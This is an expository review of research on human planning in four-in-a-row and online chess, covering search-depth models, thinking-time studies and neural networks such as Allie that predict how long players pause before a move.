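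Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the model's highest-rated line of play when it stops searching, counting both players' moves. To calculate it for a player, they ran the model with that player's fitted parameters on 5,482 positions and averaged the results. The depth is therefore a property of the fitted model, and it depends mainly on the stopping probability, since a model that rarely stops builds longer lines.

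The best fits gave depths of 4 to 6 moves, more than players said they looked ahead and more than earlier studies had found. The researchers suggest this is partly because noise builds up along each line, so the later moves are only loosely planned. The model also stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. The estimated depth is lower with a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change. Researchers can't tell from the moves exactly how readily a player stops, so the absolute depth is uncertain. Comparisons between players are more reliable, because stronger players were estimated to plan deeper across a range of stopping rules.

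### Predicting times and eye movements

A model that accurately predicts moves it wasn't fitted to has not just matched chance patterns in the data. But it may still reach those predictions by the wrong process, just as the scanning and halving programs would both pass any test that checked only telephone numbers. Response times and eye movements are a harder test because nobody had adjusted the model to match them. Unlike the unrestricted models that Jones and Dzhafarov studied, this one already had its ten quantities fixed by the moves.

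The fitted model has the same chance of stopping after every round of search, so it would spend about as long on an easy choice as on a difficult one unless it found a certain result. For the response-time test, the researchers therefore added the rule that stops when further search is unlikely to change the choice, and predicted each response time from the tree that the model had built. The correlation between predicted and actual times (on a logarithmic scale) averaged 0.35 across the 40 players, which is clearly better than chance but accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

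Unlike the table program, this model predicts a long response time because it has done more computation. But the stopping rule probably explains much of the correlation with response times, and the same rule could apply to a player who doesn't search ahead. If a player just compared the immediate appeal of several squares, a drift diffusion model would predict slower choices when two squares seemed about equally good. The correlation doesn't rule this out.

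Eye movements are more specific than response times because they show which squares a player considered. Ten people played against computer opponents while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers compared how long each person looked at each empty square with how often the model's search visited it, and found an average correlation of 0.54. People also tended to look at the squares in the model's best line of play, up to seven moves ahead, though this tendency was strongest for the first few moves.

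A player who considered only the next move would have less reason to look at squares that matter five moves later. They might still look at them, because the squares in a good line of play often belong to patterns already on the board. For example, someone who sees two black pieces in a row may look at the empty squares beside them without imagining any moves there.

The recordings also support the idea that people overlook patterns. The researchers selected positions where a version of the model that never overlooks anything had failed to predict the player's move. In most of their examples, the player had not looked at the square this version predicted. This fits better with overlooking the square than with considering and rejecting it, although the player might still have seen it in peripheral vision.

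The researchers also tested the fitted model on other decisions. Another 40 people played against the computer, then chose between two moves in each of 84 positions and rated their chances of winning in 84 more. Using only their moves from the games, the model predicted 58.6% of the choices, where guessing would give 50%, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.38 with theirs. The positions were deliberately difficult. In another test, 30 people watched short videos of play and judged whether two humans or two copies of the model were playing. They were right 55.4% of the time. This is impressive for a model with ten quantities, but these tests examine answers, so they reveal less about the process than the times and eye movements do.

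### Practice and time pressure

The researchers had 30 people play over five sessions to see what changes with practice. Estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and players overlooked fewer patterns. The weights they gave to the patterns did not become more accurate. The players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time can't explain the greater depth. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile version of the game.

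Practice might help by improving how well people recognize patterns. In a memory test, 19 people who had completed the five sessions and 19 newcomers saw board positions for ten seconds each, then tried to rebuild them. The experienced players left out fewer pieces and got fewer colors wrong, although they took longer overall and added slightly more pieces that hadn't been there. In one position, 16 experienced players correctly rebuilt a row of three, compared with 8 newcomers. This result supports the choice of patterns in the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people who recognize patterns more clearly can evaluate more positions per second and so search deeper.

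A time limit changes the process more directly. If estimated depth reflects how much people work out, it should fall when they have less time. Thirty people played games with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, chosen at random for each game. Estimated depth rose by about 0.04 moves per extra second allowed, or roughly 0.6 moves between the shortest and longest limits.

But people played no better with more time, which is surprising if they were planning further ahead. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longer time limits, which canceled out the benefit of deeper planning. It is unclear why extra time would make people less attentive. The increase in oversights may be an artifact of the fitting. Deeper search makes the model play better, so to match players who had not improved, it would have to make more mistakes of another kind. However, the researchers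 found that depth was one of the more reliable estimates, so this may not fully explain the result.

In chess, extra time does sometimes improve play. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, examined two positions that came up repeatedly in online games, with more than 12,000 moves for each. In one, the chess program Stockfish chose the same move whether it searched deeply or not. In the other, a deep search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower games thought longer in both positions, especially the second. They found better moves only in the second, where weaker players improved most.

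This suggests that people spend extra time where it helps. It doesn't show how they use the time, since they could look further ahead, compare more first moves or check for mistakes. The players also chose how fast a game to play, so people in slow and fast games may have differed in other ways. The four-in-a-row experiment avoided this problem by assigning time limits at random.

### A network that predicts the moves better

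In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained neural networks on nearly 11 million games from the mobile version to predict a person's next move. Each network has no programmed search and receives only the current board, as 72 ones and zeros marking each side's pieces. It returns a probability for each of the 36 squares. The researchers trained 25 networks of increasing size until larger ones stopped doing noticeably better.

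The largest network predicted 41.7% of moves in games it had not seen, compared with 34.9% for the planning model. The planning model had done better in the laboratory, but there it had separate parameters for each player instead of one set for everybody. On a typical move, the network gave the square the person chose a probability of about 15%, and the planning model gave it about 11%.

The network was useful for finding out what the planning model lacked. The model's favorite move differed from the human move in about 2.7 million test positions, but most positions after the opening had occurred only once. A mismatch could therefore mean that the model was wrong, or that one person had made a careless move. The network had learned from millions of similar positions, so its predictions gave a better idea of what people usually do. The researchers looked for positions where the model and network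 disagreed most, grouped them by hand and tried three changes to the model:

- People often open in a corner, especially the top left, although this has no strategic benefit. Adding a preference for corners improved the predictions slightly.
- The model often failed to block an opponent who was about to win, while people usually did block. It valued attacking moves so highly that it discarded the block before looking any further. Adding a weight for immediate threats largely fixed this.
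- People sometimes seemed to build or block rows that had no room left to become four. Adding these "phantom" patterns did not improve the predictions further.

The second change improved the process model by correcting a fault in how the search discards moves. That fault would have been hard to find by comparing the model with individual human moves. But the first two changes together closed only about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network, measured by the probabilities they gave to people's moves. Some of the remaining gap may come from habits. Kuperwajs and colleagues suspect that people play the opening quickly and without much planning.

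The network's higher accuracy shows that people's moves have regularities that the planning model misses, but not that people don't plan. If people who plan tend to make the same moves in similar positions, a large enough network can learn those moves without copying the planning. The accuracy also leaves open whether the network plans. Its layers might work out likely replies, or they might recognize much richer patterns than the planning model's four. The network performs the same sequence of calculations for every board, so the amount of computation cannot predict which moves take people longer.

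The network weakens one argument that people search ahead. The planning model predicted moves less well when the researchers removed its search, but both versions used the same simple patterns. A player with a richer sense of which positions are good might make similar moves while looking ahead less. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be missing patterns, though they found no sign that adding more would change their main results.

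### Other ways to choose the same moves

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the four-in-a-row study in an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. The evidence favors some looking ahead, especially because people's eyes move to squares several moves down the model's best line. But better pattern recognition could explain part of the improvement with practice, and the memory test also fits that explanation.

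It is less certain how people search than that they do. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared their model with 22 alternatives, including models that search every line to the same depth or play out imagined games to the end. They chose theirs as a simple representative of models that combine patterns, search and overlooking, so its success is not strong evidence that people follow its exact order of steps. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) also describes ways to plan without stepping through every move, such as breaking a problem into smaller goals or storing which situations tend to follow from which.

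Newcomers to a game may hardly search at all. The 2025 paper *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that they imagine a few quick, shallow continuations.

In one experiment in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), people watched part of a single match and predicted the next move. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of a model that uses fast, shallow simulation. The depths of 4 to 6 moves in four-in-a-row seem to conflict with this, but they depend on the stopping rule.

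A system can also look ahead without using what it finds. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row and collected the moves the models considered in their written reasoning. The models often wrote out several moves and replies. Yet for every model analyzed, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that also used the later moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite in people, although they had to infer the later moves from people's choices.

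Chen and colleagues then edited the written reasoning of three of the models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the passages about the move itself and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5% of cases, and restoring the deeper passages made almost no further difference. Experimenters can't delete a thought from a human player's deliberation, but they could change a distant part of the board in a way that affects only a reply several moves later, and check whether the player's choice changes.

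## Online chess: when human players spend their clock

A chess player with a clock has to decide how long to think as well as what to play. Time spent on one move leaves less for the others, and a player whose clock runs out loses. Chess websites record each move and how long it took, so researchers can study millions of these decisions. They can also compare each move with the move of a chess program that plays much better than any human.

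*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) used such records to test whether people think longer in positions where thinking is more useful. Its theory describes only how a sensible player would divide up the time, whereas the planning model for four-in-a-row described the steps by which a player chooses a move.

### When thinking is worth the time

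The theory comes from artificial intelligence. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a computer with limited time should treat each piece of thinking as an action with its own benefit and cost. Researchers call this approach rational metareasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes the rule, which in words is

value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

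The computer should carry out the computation with the highest value. Once no computation has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act.

Suppose a chess player could spend ten more seconds checking a capture. If the check would raise the player's chance of winning by 3 percentage points on average, and the lost time would lower it by 1 point, the player should make the check because it yields a net gain of 2 points. Near the end of the game, losing the same ten seconds might lower the chance of winning by 5 points. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that a player who is short of time may then sensibly ignore a complicated move instead of trying to work out where it leads.

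### Measuring the benefit

Russek and colleagues analyzed 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. The games used 11 time controls, which set how much time each player starts with and how many seconds the clock gains after each move. The fastest gave each player one minute for the whole game, and the slowest gave 30 minutes plus 20 seconds per move. The researchers left out each player's first seven moves, which people often know by heart.

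The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking could help in each position. They used its ratings at depth 1, where it only rates the position that each possible move would produce, to represent a player's first impression. Its ratings at depth 15 represented the result of careful thought, because at that depth it looks 15 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and plays better than a grandmaster. The researchers converted the ratings into chances of winning, from 0 to 1, ignoring the time left on the clocks.

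The benefit of computation is then

benefit = U(D) − U(S)

where D is the best move according to the deep search, S is the best move according to the shallow search, and U is the deep search's rating in both cases.

Suppose the shallow search rates moves A and B at 0.60 and 0.55, and the deep search rates them at 0.45 and 0.70. The shallow search rates A higher and the deep search rates B higher, so the benefit of thinking is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The calculation uses A's deep rating instead of its shallow rating of 0.60, which the deep search showed was too optimistic. If both searches had rated A higher, the benefit would have been zero, since thinking would not have changed the move.

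In one real position, Black can capture a pawn with the queen. The capture looks best at depth 1, but it takes the queen away from Black's king, and White can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. A different queen move prevents the attack. The benefit of thinking is high here because it can keep Black from losing the game.

### Longer where it helps, on average

In all 11 time controls, players took longer over positions with a larger benefit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, roughly 1% of the starting time in both cases. Time rose less steeply at higher benefits, and a square-root curve fitted better than a straight line. On such a curve, raising the benefit from 0 to 0.1 adds as much time as raising it from 0.1 to 0.4.

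These averages combine a very large number of moves. Within a single game, the rank correlation between the benefit and a player's times was much weaker, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for most groups of players. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the player always thought longer when the benefit was greater, while 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in rank. The benefit therefore barely predicts how long someone will think about a particular move, and a long pause is weak evidence that the benefit was large.

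The link was somewhat stronger among better players. This could have been an artifact, because a shallow Stockfish search may be closer to a strong player's first impression than to a beginner's. Russek and colleagues repeated the analysis using a program trained to imitate weaker players to estimate first impressions, and the pattern remained.

### Thinking that changes nothing

The benefit of computation depends on what the deep search finds, which players can't know before they have done the thinking, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They represented the possible deep ratings of each move as a bell curve centered on its shallow rating. They set the curve's standard deviation, or width, to the difference between the move's shallow and deep ratings. They then averaged the benefit over all the results that the deep search might have produced for the five moves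 that looked best at depth 1.

In the example, the ratings of A and B both changed by 0.15. Their curves are therefore centered on 0.60 and 0.55, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two ratings vary independently, A stays ahead about 59% of the time, and in those cases thinking has no benefit. B overtakes A the other 41% of the time, by 0.15 on average, so the expected benefit of thinking is 0.41 × 0.15, or about 0.06.

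The table compares this position with two others that give the same first impression.

| Shallow ratings of A and B | Deep ratings of A and B | Benefit | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.45 and 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.61 and 0.54 | 0 | Almost 0 |

In the middle row, the deep search confirms that A is best, so the true benefit is zero. But the first impressions are just as unreliable as in the top row, so a player has equally good reason to check them. In the bottom row, the first impressions are almost exactly right.

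If players respond to this uncertainty, they should think longer in the middle position than in the bottom one, although thinking would not change the move in either. Russek and colleagues found that among positions with a true benefit of zero, players did think longer when the expected benefit was higher. Across all positions, the expected benefit also predicted thinking times better than the true benefit did.

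The expected benefit still uses information that players don't have. Its uncertainty comes from comparing the shallow ratings with the deep ones, so the calculation assumes players know how unreliable their first impressions are in each position. Russek and colleagues present this as a simplification and suggest that people could learn to estimate their likely error from features of the position.

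### What a second costs

Sigman, Etchemendy and colleagues (2010), in *Response time distributions in rapid chess*, had earlier estimated how much material a player's remaining time was worth in three-minute games. When Black had 20 to 30 seconds left and White had 17, White had only an even chance of winning even when a knight or bishop ahead, so about eight seconds were worth a piece. Time mattered much less earlier in the game. If Black had plenty of time, a drop from 150 to 50 seconds on White's clock hurt White about as much as losing a small fraction of a pawn.

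This helps explain why thinking times might level off as the benefit grows. Suppose the cost of thinking, as a loss in the chance of winning, is

cost = 4 × (time spent / time left)²

The penalty is then 0.04 for spending 10% of the remaining time and 0.16 for spending 20%. A player should accept a penalty only if the benefit is at least as large, so four times the benefit justifies only twice the time. The same benefit also justifies longer thinking when the player has more time left.

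The numbers in this formula are invented, but Russek and colleagues measured how much using time reduces a player's chance of winning, based on how often players won with different amounts of time left. This loss grew faster and faster as players used up their clocks, and an ideal player facing it would show the same kind of flattening curve. This is decent evidence because the researchers did not use players' thinking times to calculate the loss. However, to predict average times they had to assume how long a human search takes, and they used Stockfish's search times multiplied by 20,000. The match is therefore in the shape of the curve, not in the number of seconds.

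Real players also differed from the ideal player. The ideal player moves faster as the clock runs down, but people were slowest with a moderate amount of time left and faster at both the start and the end. They also played at different speeds in different time controls even when the time left, the position's rating and the benefit were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical pace for each time control instead of working out afresh what they lose by using more time.

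In *A Check for Rational Inattention* (2023), the economist Greg Howard tested more strictly whether players spend the right amount of time on their moves. If they do, the last second spent on a move should raise their chance of winning, by improving the move, as much as the lost time lowers it. Howard compared moves by the same player at the same stage of the game, in similar positions but under different time controls. In one-minute games, an extra second of thought raised the chance of winning by at most about 1.1 percentage points, while the lost time lowered it by 1.7 points. Players were therefore thinking for too long, mainly those who were weaker or had little time left. For the strongest players, Howard found no clear departure from the ideal.

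In one-minute games, Lichess beeps and changes the color of the clock when a player has ten seconds left. Howard found that players then moved faster and made bigger mistakes. The clock was already visible, so a player who had been judging correctly how long to spend on each move would have had little reason to change pace. Weaker players reacted more strongly, which fits the finding that they had been spending too long.

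Howard's results don't contradict those of Russek and colleagues. People can think longer where it helps more and still think for too long overall.

### Why slow moves tend to be worse

The moves that professional chess players spend longest on tend to be worse, although we might expect them to be better if thinking improves moves. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined 80,359 moves from professional games in which each player had at least two hours. For every extra minute a player spent on a move, the chance that it was the move Stockfish ranked best fell by 2.3 percentage points.

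Howard found the same relationship on Lichess. For each extra second spent, the move was about 0.04 pawns worse in three-minute games and 0.02 pawns worse in five-minute games. (Chess programs measure an advantage in pawns.) Players spent 1.7 seconds longer per move in five-minute games than in three-minute games. But when Howard considered only the extra time that came from the longer time limit, each additional second made moves about 0.03 pawns better.

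The two results are compatible because hard positions take longer and also lead to more mistakes. The following invented numbers show how this works.

| Position | Three-minute game | Five-minute game |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 seconds, 0.10 pawns lost | 3 seconds, 0.07 pawns lost |
| Hard | 6 seconds, 0.50 pawns lost | 9 seconds, 0.40 pawns lost |

Within either game, the slower move is much worse. But the move played in each position is better in the five-minute game, by about 0.03 pawns per extra second. A researcher who looked at only one time control might wrongly conclude that thinking harms people's play.

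Sunde and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty by taking into account how many positions Stockfish had to examine, how far apart its two best moves were, and how much time the player had left. Slower moves were still worse, by 1.6 percentage points per minute. One possible reason is that a position can be hard for one player and easy for another. Someone who sees the right move immediately will play it, while someone who doesn't will keep looking and may never find it. Slow moves would then be worse even if everyone faced the same position and benefited from thinking.

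Sunde and colleagues explain this with a version of the drift diffusion model in which people don't know beforehand how far apart the options are. Thinking for longer provides more evidence, but if someone is still undecided after several minutes, the evidence so far has probably been weak.

It is therefore safer to compare the same position under different time limits, without sorting the moves by how long they took. Kuperwajs and colleagues did this with their two chess positions. In the position where slower games led to better moves, weaker players' thinking times increased most as the time limit grew. Stronger players already played good moves in the fastest games, so they probably had less to gain from thinking. A single figure for the benefit of thinking in each position can't show this difference between players.

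These selection effects are less of a problem for the main result of Russek and colleagues, because they calculated the benefit from the position and not from the player's move. But positions with a large benefit may also be difficult in other ways, and players could be responding to that difficulty.

### How players might know when to think

Russek and colleagues claim only that players behave roughly as they would if they weighed benefits against drawbacks. They make no claim about whether players actually do this, or how. In Marr's terms, their hypothesis is at the computational level. Thinking time is process data about the choice of a move, but they treat it as an outcome to explain.

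Some simpler explanations predict part of the same pattern. For example, people may slow down whenever two moves seem about equally good, as in the standard drift diffusion model. In the professional games, players took about 38 seconds longer when the two best moves were equal than when the best was ahead by a full pawn. Close options also tend to raise the expected benefit of thinking, because a small change in the ratings can change the choice.

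The two explanations predict different thinking times when a player knows that two moves are equally good. Further thought gains the player nothing, so the benefit explanation predicts a quick move, whereas a simple drift diffusion process would be at its slowest. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), an analysis of fast Lichess games, average thinking time peaked when the best two moves were about a tenth of a pawn apart rather than equal. This slightly favors the benefit explanation, but the peak was broad and the sample included only about 3,300 moves.

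The complexity of a position may also explain how long players think. Sunde and colleagues found that professionals took about two seconds longer for every million additional positions that Stockfish had to examine to reach a fixed depth. No human examines a million positions, but the program's work and the player's time may both depend on how many plausible moves and replies there are. In many laboratory tasks, people take longer to choose when they have more options, and the increase levels off, which could also produce a curve like the one Russek and colleagues found. They reply that this wouldn't explain why the time control matters.

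Stockfish's evaluations also miss some of what makes a position hard for people. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rated as almost exactly even. In many of them, one side consistently did better in human games than the players' ratings predicted, typically by about two percentage points. Players on the other side also thought longer. That side may be harder to play, though the people who choose those openings may also differ from other players.

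Thinking times also depend on more than the current position. Sigman and colleagues found that after one slow move, the next tended to be slow, and that the link was stronger between a player's move and the opponent's reply. They concluded that the position alone doesn't determine the time, though the correlations don't prove this, since one complicated position often leads to another. But players also sped up sharply near the end of the game, when the variety of moves people played had fallen only slightly, which suggests that they were hurrying because of the clock.

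*Learning to select computations* (2017) suggests that people learn to use a task's features to predict which thinking will be useful. Players probably don't calculate the expected benefit of every possible line of thought, because this could take longer than the thinking it is supposed to save. A chess player who has lost many games after leaving the king undefended might slow down whenever the king looks exposed. The player's thinking times would then rise with the benefit of computation, even though the player never estimated that benefit. A program trained to predict thinking times could learn the same cue without searching for a move.

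Alternatively, a player may look ahead until no new problems appear. A researcher could test this by moving one distant piece so that the apparent threat to the king no longer works. A player who relies on how exposed the king looks should still slow down, while one who stops when the problems run out should finish sooner.

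## Chess programs trained to predict thinking time

Engineers have trained neural networks on online chess records to predict how long a person will think about a move, mainly to build realistic opponents. A program that always replies instantly doesn't feel like a person, and its opponent can't try to win by running down its clock. These networks output a predicted time, as the table program did for the list of names, but they also do so for positions nobody has played before. This makes it more tempting to conclude that they work through a position as a player would.

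### How Allie predicts a pause

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie to imitate human players of different strengths, including their pauses and resignations. Allie is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It treats a game much like a sentence, in which each of 1,968 possible moves, such as moving a piece from e2 to e4, is one word. The network receives the moves played so far, the time control and both players' ratings. It isn't given the board position, which can be worked out from the moves, or the time left on either player's clock.

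Elo chess ratings run from about 500 for beginners to 3,000 for top professionals. Allie represents a rating as a blend of two learned codes, one for each end of the scale, so a player rated 1,750 gets an equal mix of both.

The network passes this information through a fixed stack of layers, which ends in a long list of numbers for the current point in the game. Three output heads read that list:

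- The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, including resignation.
- The time head gives the number of seconds a person would take.
- The value head gives the expected result, from −1 if Black is sure to win to 1 if White is.

The time head is linear, so it multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds the results. Anything that distinguishes a one-second move from a one-minute move must therefore already be in the list.

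During training, the network adjusts its connections to reduce a total penalty. For each move, the penalty is

−log(probability of the move played) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

Zhang and colleagues rescaled the times to a variance of 1 and gave the three parts equal weight. The penalty depends only on the network's outputs, not on how it computes them.

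The training data came from 91 million fast games played on Lichess in 2022, in which each player usually had three to five minutes. On new games, the correlation between predicted and actual thinking times was 0.697, so the predictions accounted for about 49% of the variation. This is a strong result given how irregular human thinking time is. But the correlation pools moves from different games, so it reflects how well Allie predicts differences between players and time controls as well as differences between positions within a game.

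Zhang and colleagues let people play against several versions of Allie on Lichess. Many players liked the program, but a repeated complaint was that it sometimes waited a long time when there was only one reasonable move. One player found it odd that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, since a person would have planned the capture in advance and played it at once. The players knew they were facing a program, which may have made them quicker to notice such delays. Still, someone who has planned a combination has already done the thinking, so the remaining moves should be fast even if the board looks complicated.

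### Giving the network a clock

*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) predicts thinking times with a separate network that receives the board, the last 12 moves (counting both sides), the player's rating and both players' clocks. The network gives a probability to each of 30 time ranges, most of them one second wide, and the predicted time is the average of these ranges, weighted by probability. On positions selected with Allie's rules, which leave out the opening and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with human times and an average error of 4.1 seconds.

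Johnson found that the network gave much the same probabilities whatever the position, and that correcting them afterwards did not help. One suggested reason is that the training penalty for missing long thinks was smaller than under Allie's squared error. Another is that ChessMimic uses a separate network for each range of ratings, usually 100 points wide, so no network can learn from the differences between weak and strong players. Both reasons are plausible, but the training penalty is also lowest when the probabilities are exactly right, so in principle it leads to the correct average. Allie is also about 40 times as large and receives the whole game, and the two programs were tested on different positions. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

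Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured the effect of the clock more directly by training two nearly identical networks. One received the time control, both clocks and the time spent on each of the last eight moves, while the other received zeros instead. On almost 1.5 million positions from May 2026, the average error in predicted thinking time was 2.33 seconds with this information and 3.45 seconds without it. The difference was clearest when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. People then took 1.2 seconds on average, while the network with clock information predicted 1.3 seconds and the other predicted 3.1.

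The zeros hide the time control as well as the clocks, so the second network cannot distinguish a one-minute game from a ten-minute game. Dziwniel and Lu also balanced the training data across three speeds of play, while only 13% of the test positions came from the slowest. This mismatch probably explains why the second network predicted times that were too long even when players had plenty of time left (5.2 seconds on average, against an actual 4.5). Even so, giving a network the clocks and time control removes about a third of the error, although neither indicates which moves are good.

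Both networks predict a separate time for each legal move. They start with probabilities for the position as a whole, then adjust them for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. In the same position, they can therefore predict a short time for a routine recapture and a long one for a dangerous sacrifice. The error is 2.33 seconds when the network receives the move the person played, and 2.43 seconds when it averages over the moves people are likely to play. Removing the adjustments raises the error to 3.75 seconds, but this probably exaggerates their value, because the network learned the rest of its prediction with them in place.

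Knowing the move helps a network predict thinking time partly because the move results from the player's thinking. Someone who gives up a queen, for example, has probably calculated the consequences, so a network that receives this move can predict a long thinking time without calculating them itself.

Dziwniel and Lu also ran two tests in which they changed the information about time but not the board. In the first, they took positions where players were nearly out of time and changed the network's clock input to show plenty. People had blundered in 11.6% of these positions. The network's moves were blunders 11.4% of the time with the real clock and 9.0% with the altered one. In the second test, they replaced each position's clocks and recent move times with those from a random position with the same time control. With the real data, a larger version of their network had predicted moves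 made in severe time trouble more accurately than Maia-3, a leading network without clock inputs, by 4.9 percentage points. The swap reduced that lead by 4.3 percentage points.

These tests are good evidence that the network uses the clock, because only the clock changed. They scored the moves rather than the predicted times, but the comparison of the two networks leaves little doubt that the clock affects the times too. A similar test for deliberation would keep the clock the same and change what a player would find by looking ahead.

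*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) describes a chess program that people steer with written prompts. One version is also trained to predict the delay before each move. The program in *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) uses the clock to predict moves but doesn't predict thinking times.

### Does an accurate predictor have to search?

There is a natural argument that a network such as Allie must deliberate in some sense:

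1. How long people think depends on what they find when they look ahead.
2. To predict their times accurately, a network therefore needs to know what they would find.
3. In a new position, it can know this only by looking ahead itself.
4. So a network that predicts times accurately in new positions must look ahead.

The claim about people is partly true. A player who is about to capture a pawn and notices a threat of checkmate will usually stop to think. But how long players think also depends on the clock and, the results of Russek and colleagues suggest, on how unreliable their first impression seems.

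The next step, from accurate times to knowledge of what people would find, depends on how accurate the predictions are. Allie's training penalizes the squared error. For a group of positions that the network cannot tell apart, the expected squared error of a prediction is

variance of the actual times + (average actual time − prediction)²

The prediction affects only the second part, so the best prediction is the average.

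Suppose a capture looks attractive in every position in the group. In 70% of them it works, and people play it after 2 seconds. In the other 30% there is a hidden problem, and people take 12 seconds. If the network has to give one prediction for all of them, the one with the lowest expected squared error is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 seconds, even though nobody takes 5 seconds. Its expected squared error is 21, compared with 30 for predicting 2 seconds every time. The network can reach this answer without following the capture any further. The same is true if predictions are judged by average absolute error, where the best prediction is the median, 2 seconds.

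This also helps explain why Allie's predictions tend to be too short for moves that people thought about for a long time. In the example, it would predict 5 seconds for every 12-second move. Zhang and colleagues say that training rewards the network for hedging, because people play most moves in these games in under 5 seconds.

A network that followed the capture and found the hidden problem would make no errors in this example, so training favors looking ahead if the network can learn to do it. But a correlation of 0.7 doesn't show that it has learned this. Suppose half of all positions are obvious recaptures, which always take 1 second, and the other half are complicated positions, which take 3 seconds or 15 seconds equally often. A network that only recognizes complicated positions will predict 1 second for the recaptures and 9 seconds for everything else. Its predictions will have a correlation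 of 0.69 with the actual times, almost the same as Allie's, although it can't distinguish the 3-second positions from the 15-second ones.

Real networks have many such cues. Dziwniel and Lu's network receives the clocks and recent tempo directly. Allie doesn't, but it can roughly estimate the time left from the time control and the number of moves already played. The number of pieces under attack and the number of plausible moves are both signs of complexity. The policy head already has to estimate how likely people are to play each move, and people will probably move faster when one move gets nearly all the probability than when several share it.

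It is also doubtful that a network must look ahead to learn what people would find by looking ahead. It may instead recognize positions in which a certain kind of problem is common. Allie's value head predicted the results of games about as well as Stockfish did after examining a million positions, although Allie had the advantage of knowing the players' ratings. This shows that a network can approximate the result of a long search in a single pass, but not whether Allie did so by recognition or by some hidden form of look-ahead.

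In one game, Allie gave Black a 67% chance of winning although White could force a win by sacrificing the queen, which the human player did. The time head and the value head use the same list of numbers. If that list had contained the outcome of the sacrifice in a usable form, the value head would probably have learned to use it. A single position can't show that Allie never looks ahead, but Allie was generally weak at sacrifices and checkmates, where looking a few moves ahead matters most.

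The amount of computation Allie does is almost unrelated to the thinking time it predicts. It uses the same layers whether it predicts a one-second or a one-minute move. The computation grows slightly as the game goes on, because there are more earlier moves to process, but it doesn't depend on how difficult the position is. Allie is therefore not reproducing a human search that lasts a minute in one position and a second in another.

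The network could still contain a short search of fixed length. As the experiments on memory showed, a system can examine several possibilities at once, so the layers might follow a few lines in parallel in every position. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal states to find out. The network's accuracy supports only the weaker conclusion that it represents features of the game on which people's thinking times depend. These may include what happens several moves later in some positions, but the correlation doesn't show how often.

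### Predictions that would be harder to fake

Predicting the full distribution of times, as ChessMimic and the networks of Dziwniel and Lu do, is more informative than predicting only the average. In the example with the hidden problem, a network that doesn't look ahead can give a probability of 70% to 2 seconds and 30% to 12 seconds, instead of an average of 5 seconds. But it still makes the same prediction for every position. The argument would be much stronger if the network gave nearly all the probability to 12 seconds in the positions with the hidden problem, and to 2 seconds in the others. ChessMimic is a long way from this, because its probabilities hardly vary between positions.

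No network could predict thinking times perfectly, because different players take different times over the same position, and the same player may take longer on a bad day. Researchers should therefore compare a network's accuracy with how consistent people are, which they could measure by giving many players the same positions under the same time control.

Researchers could also choose positions in which the visible cues are misleading. Suppose White can sacrifice a bishop to attack the black king. The attack works if a black knight is on one square but fails if the knight is one square over, where it can get back to defend. The two positions look almost identical, so a network that has only learned what promising attacks look like should predict similar times for both. If people take much longer over one of them, and the network predicts this across hundreds of such pairs, it probably represents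 whether the attack works.

The positions would need to be unlike those in the training games. A network trained on billions of examples may have learned that knights on certain squares defend well against certain attacks, and it could rely on that knowledge of chess instead of following the attack move by move. This shortcut would be less useful for unusual arrangements of pieces in which the familiar rules fail.

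Predicting the time for each move is another demanding test if researchers choose the moves carefully. In the position where the queen can take a pawn but allows a checkmate, people who take the pawn have probably played quickly, while those who choose the quiet defensive move have probably seen the danger first. To predict this difference, a network has to represent the quiet move as one that people tend to find late. Using the actual move instead of averaging over the likely moves reduced Dziwniel and Lu's average error by only 0.1 seconds, but that average includes many positions where everybody plays the same obvious move. The gain could be much larger, and more revealing, in positions where the best move looks poor until a player has examined it.

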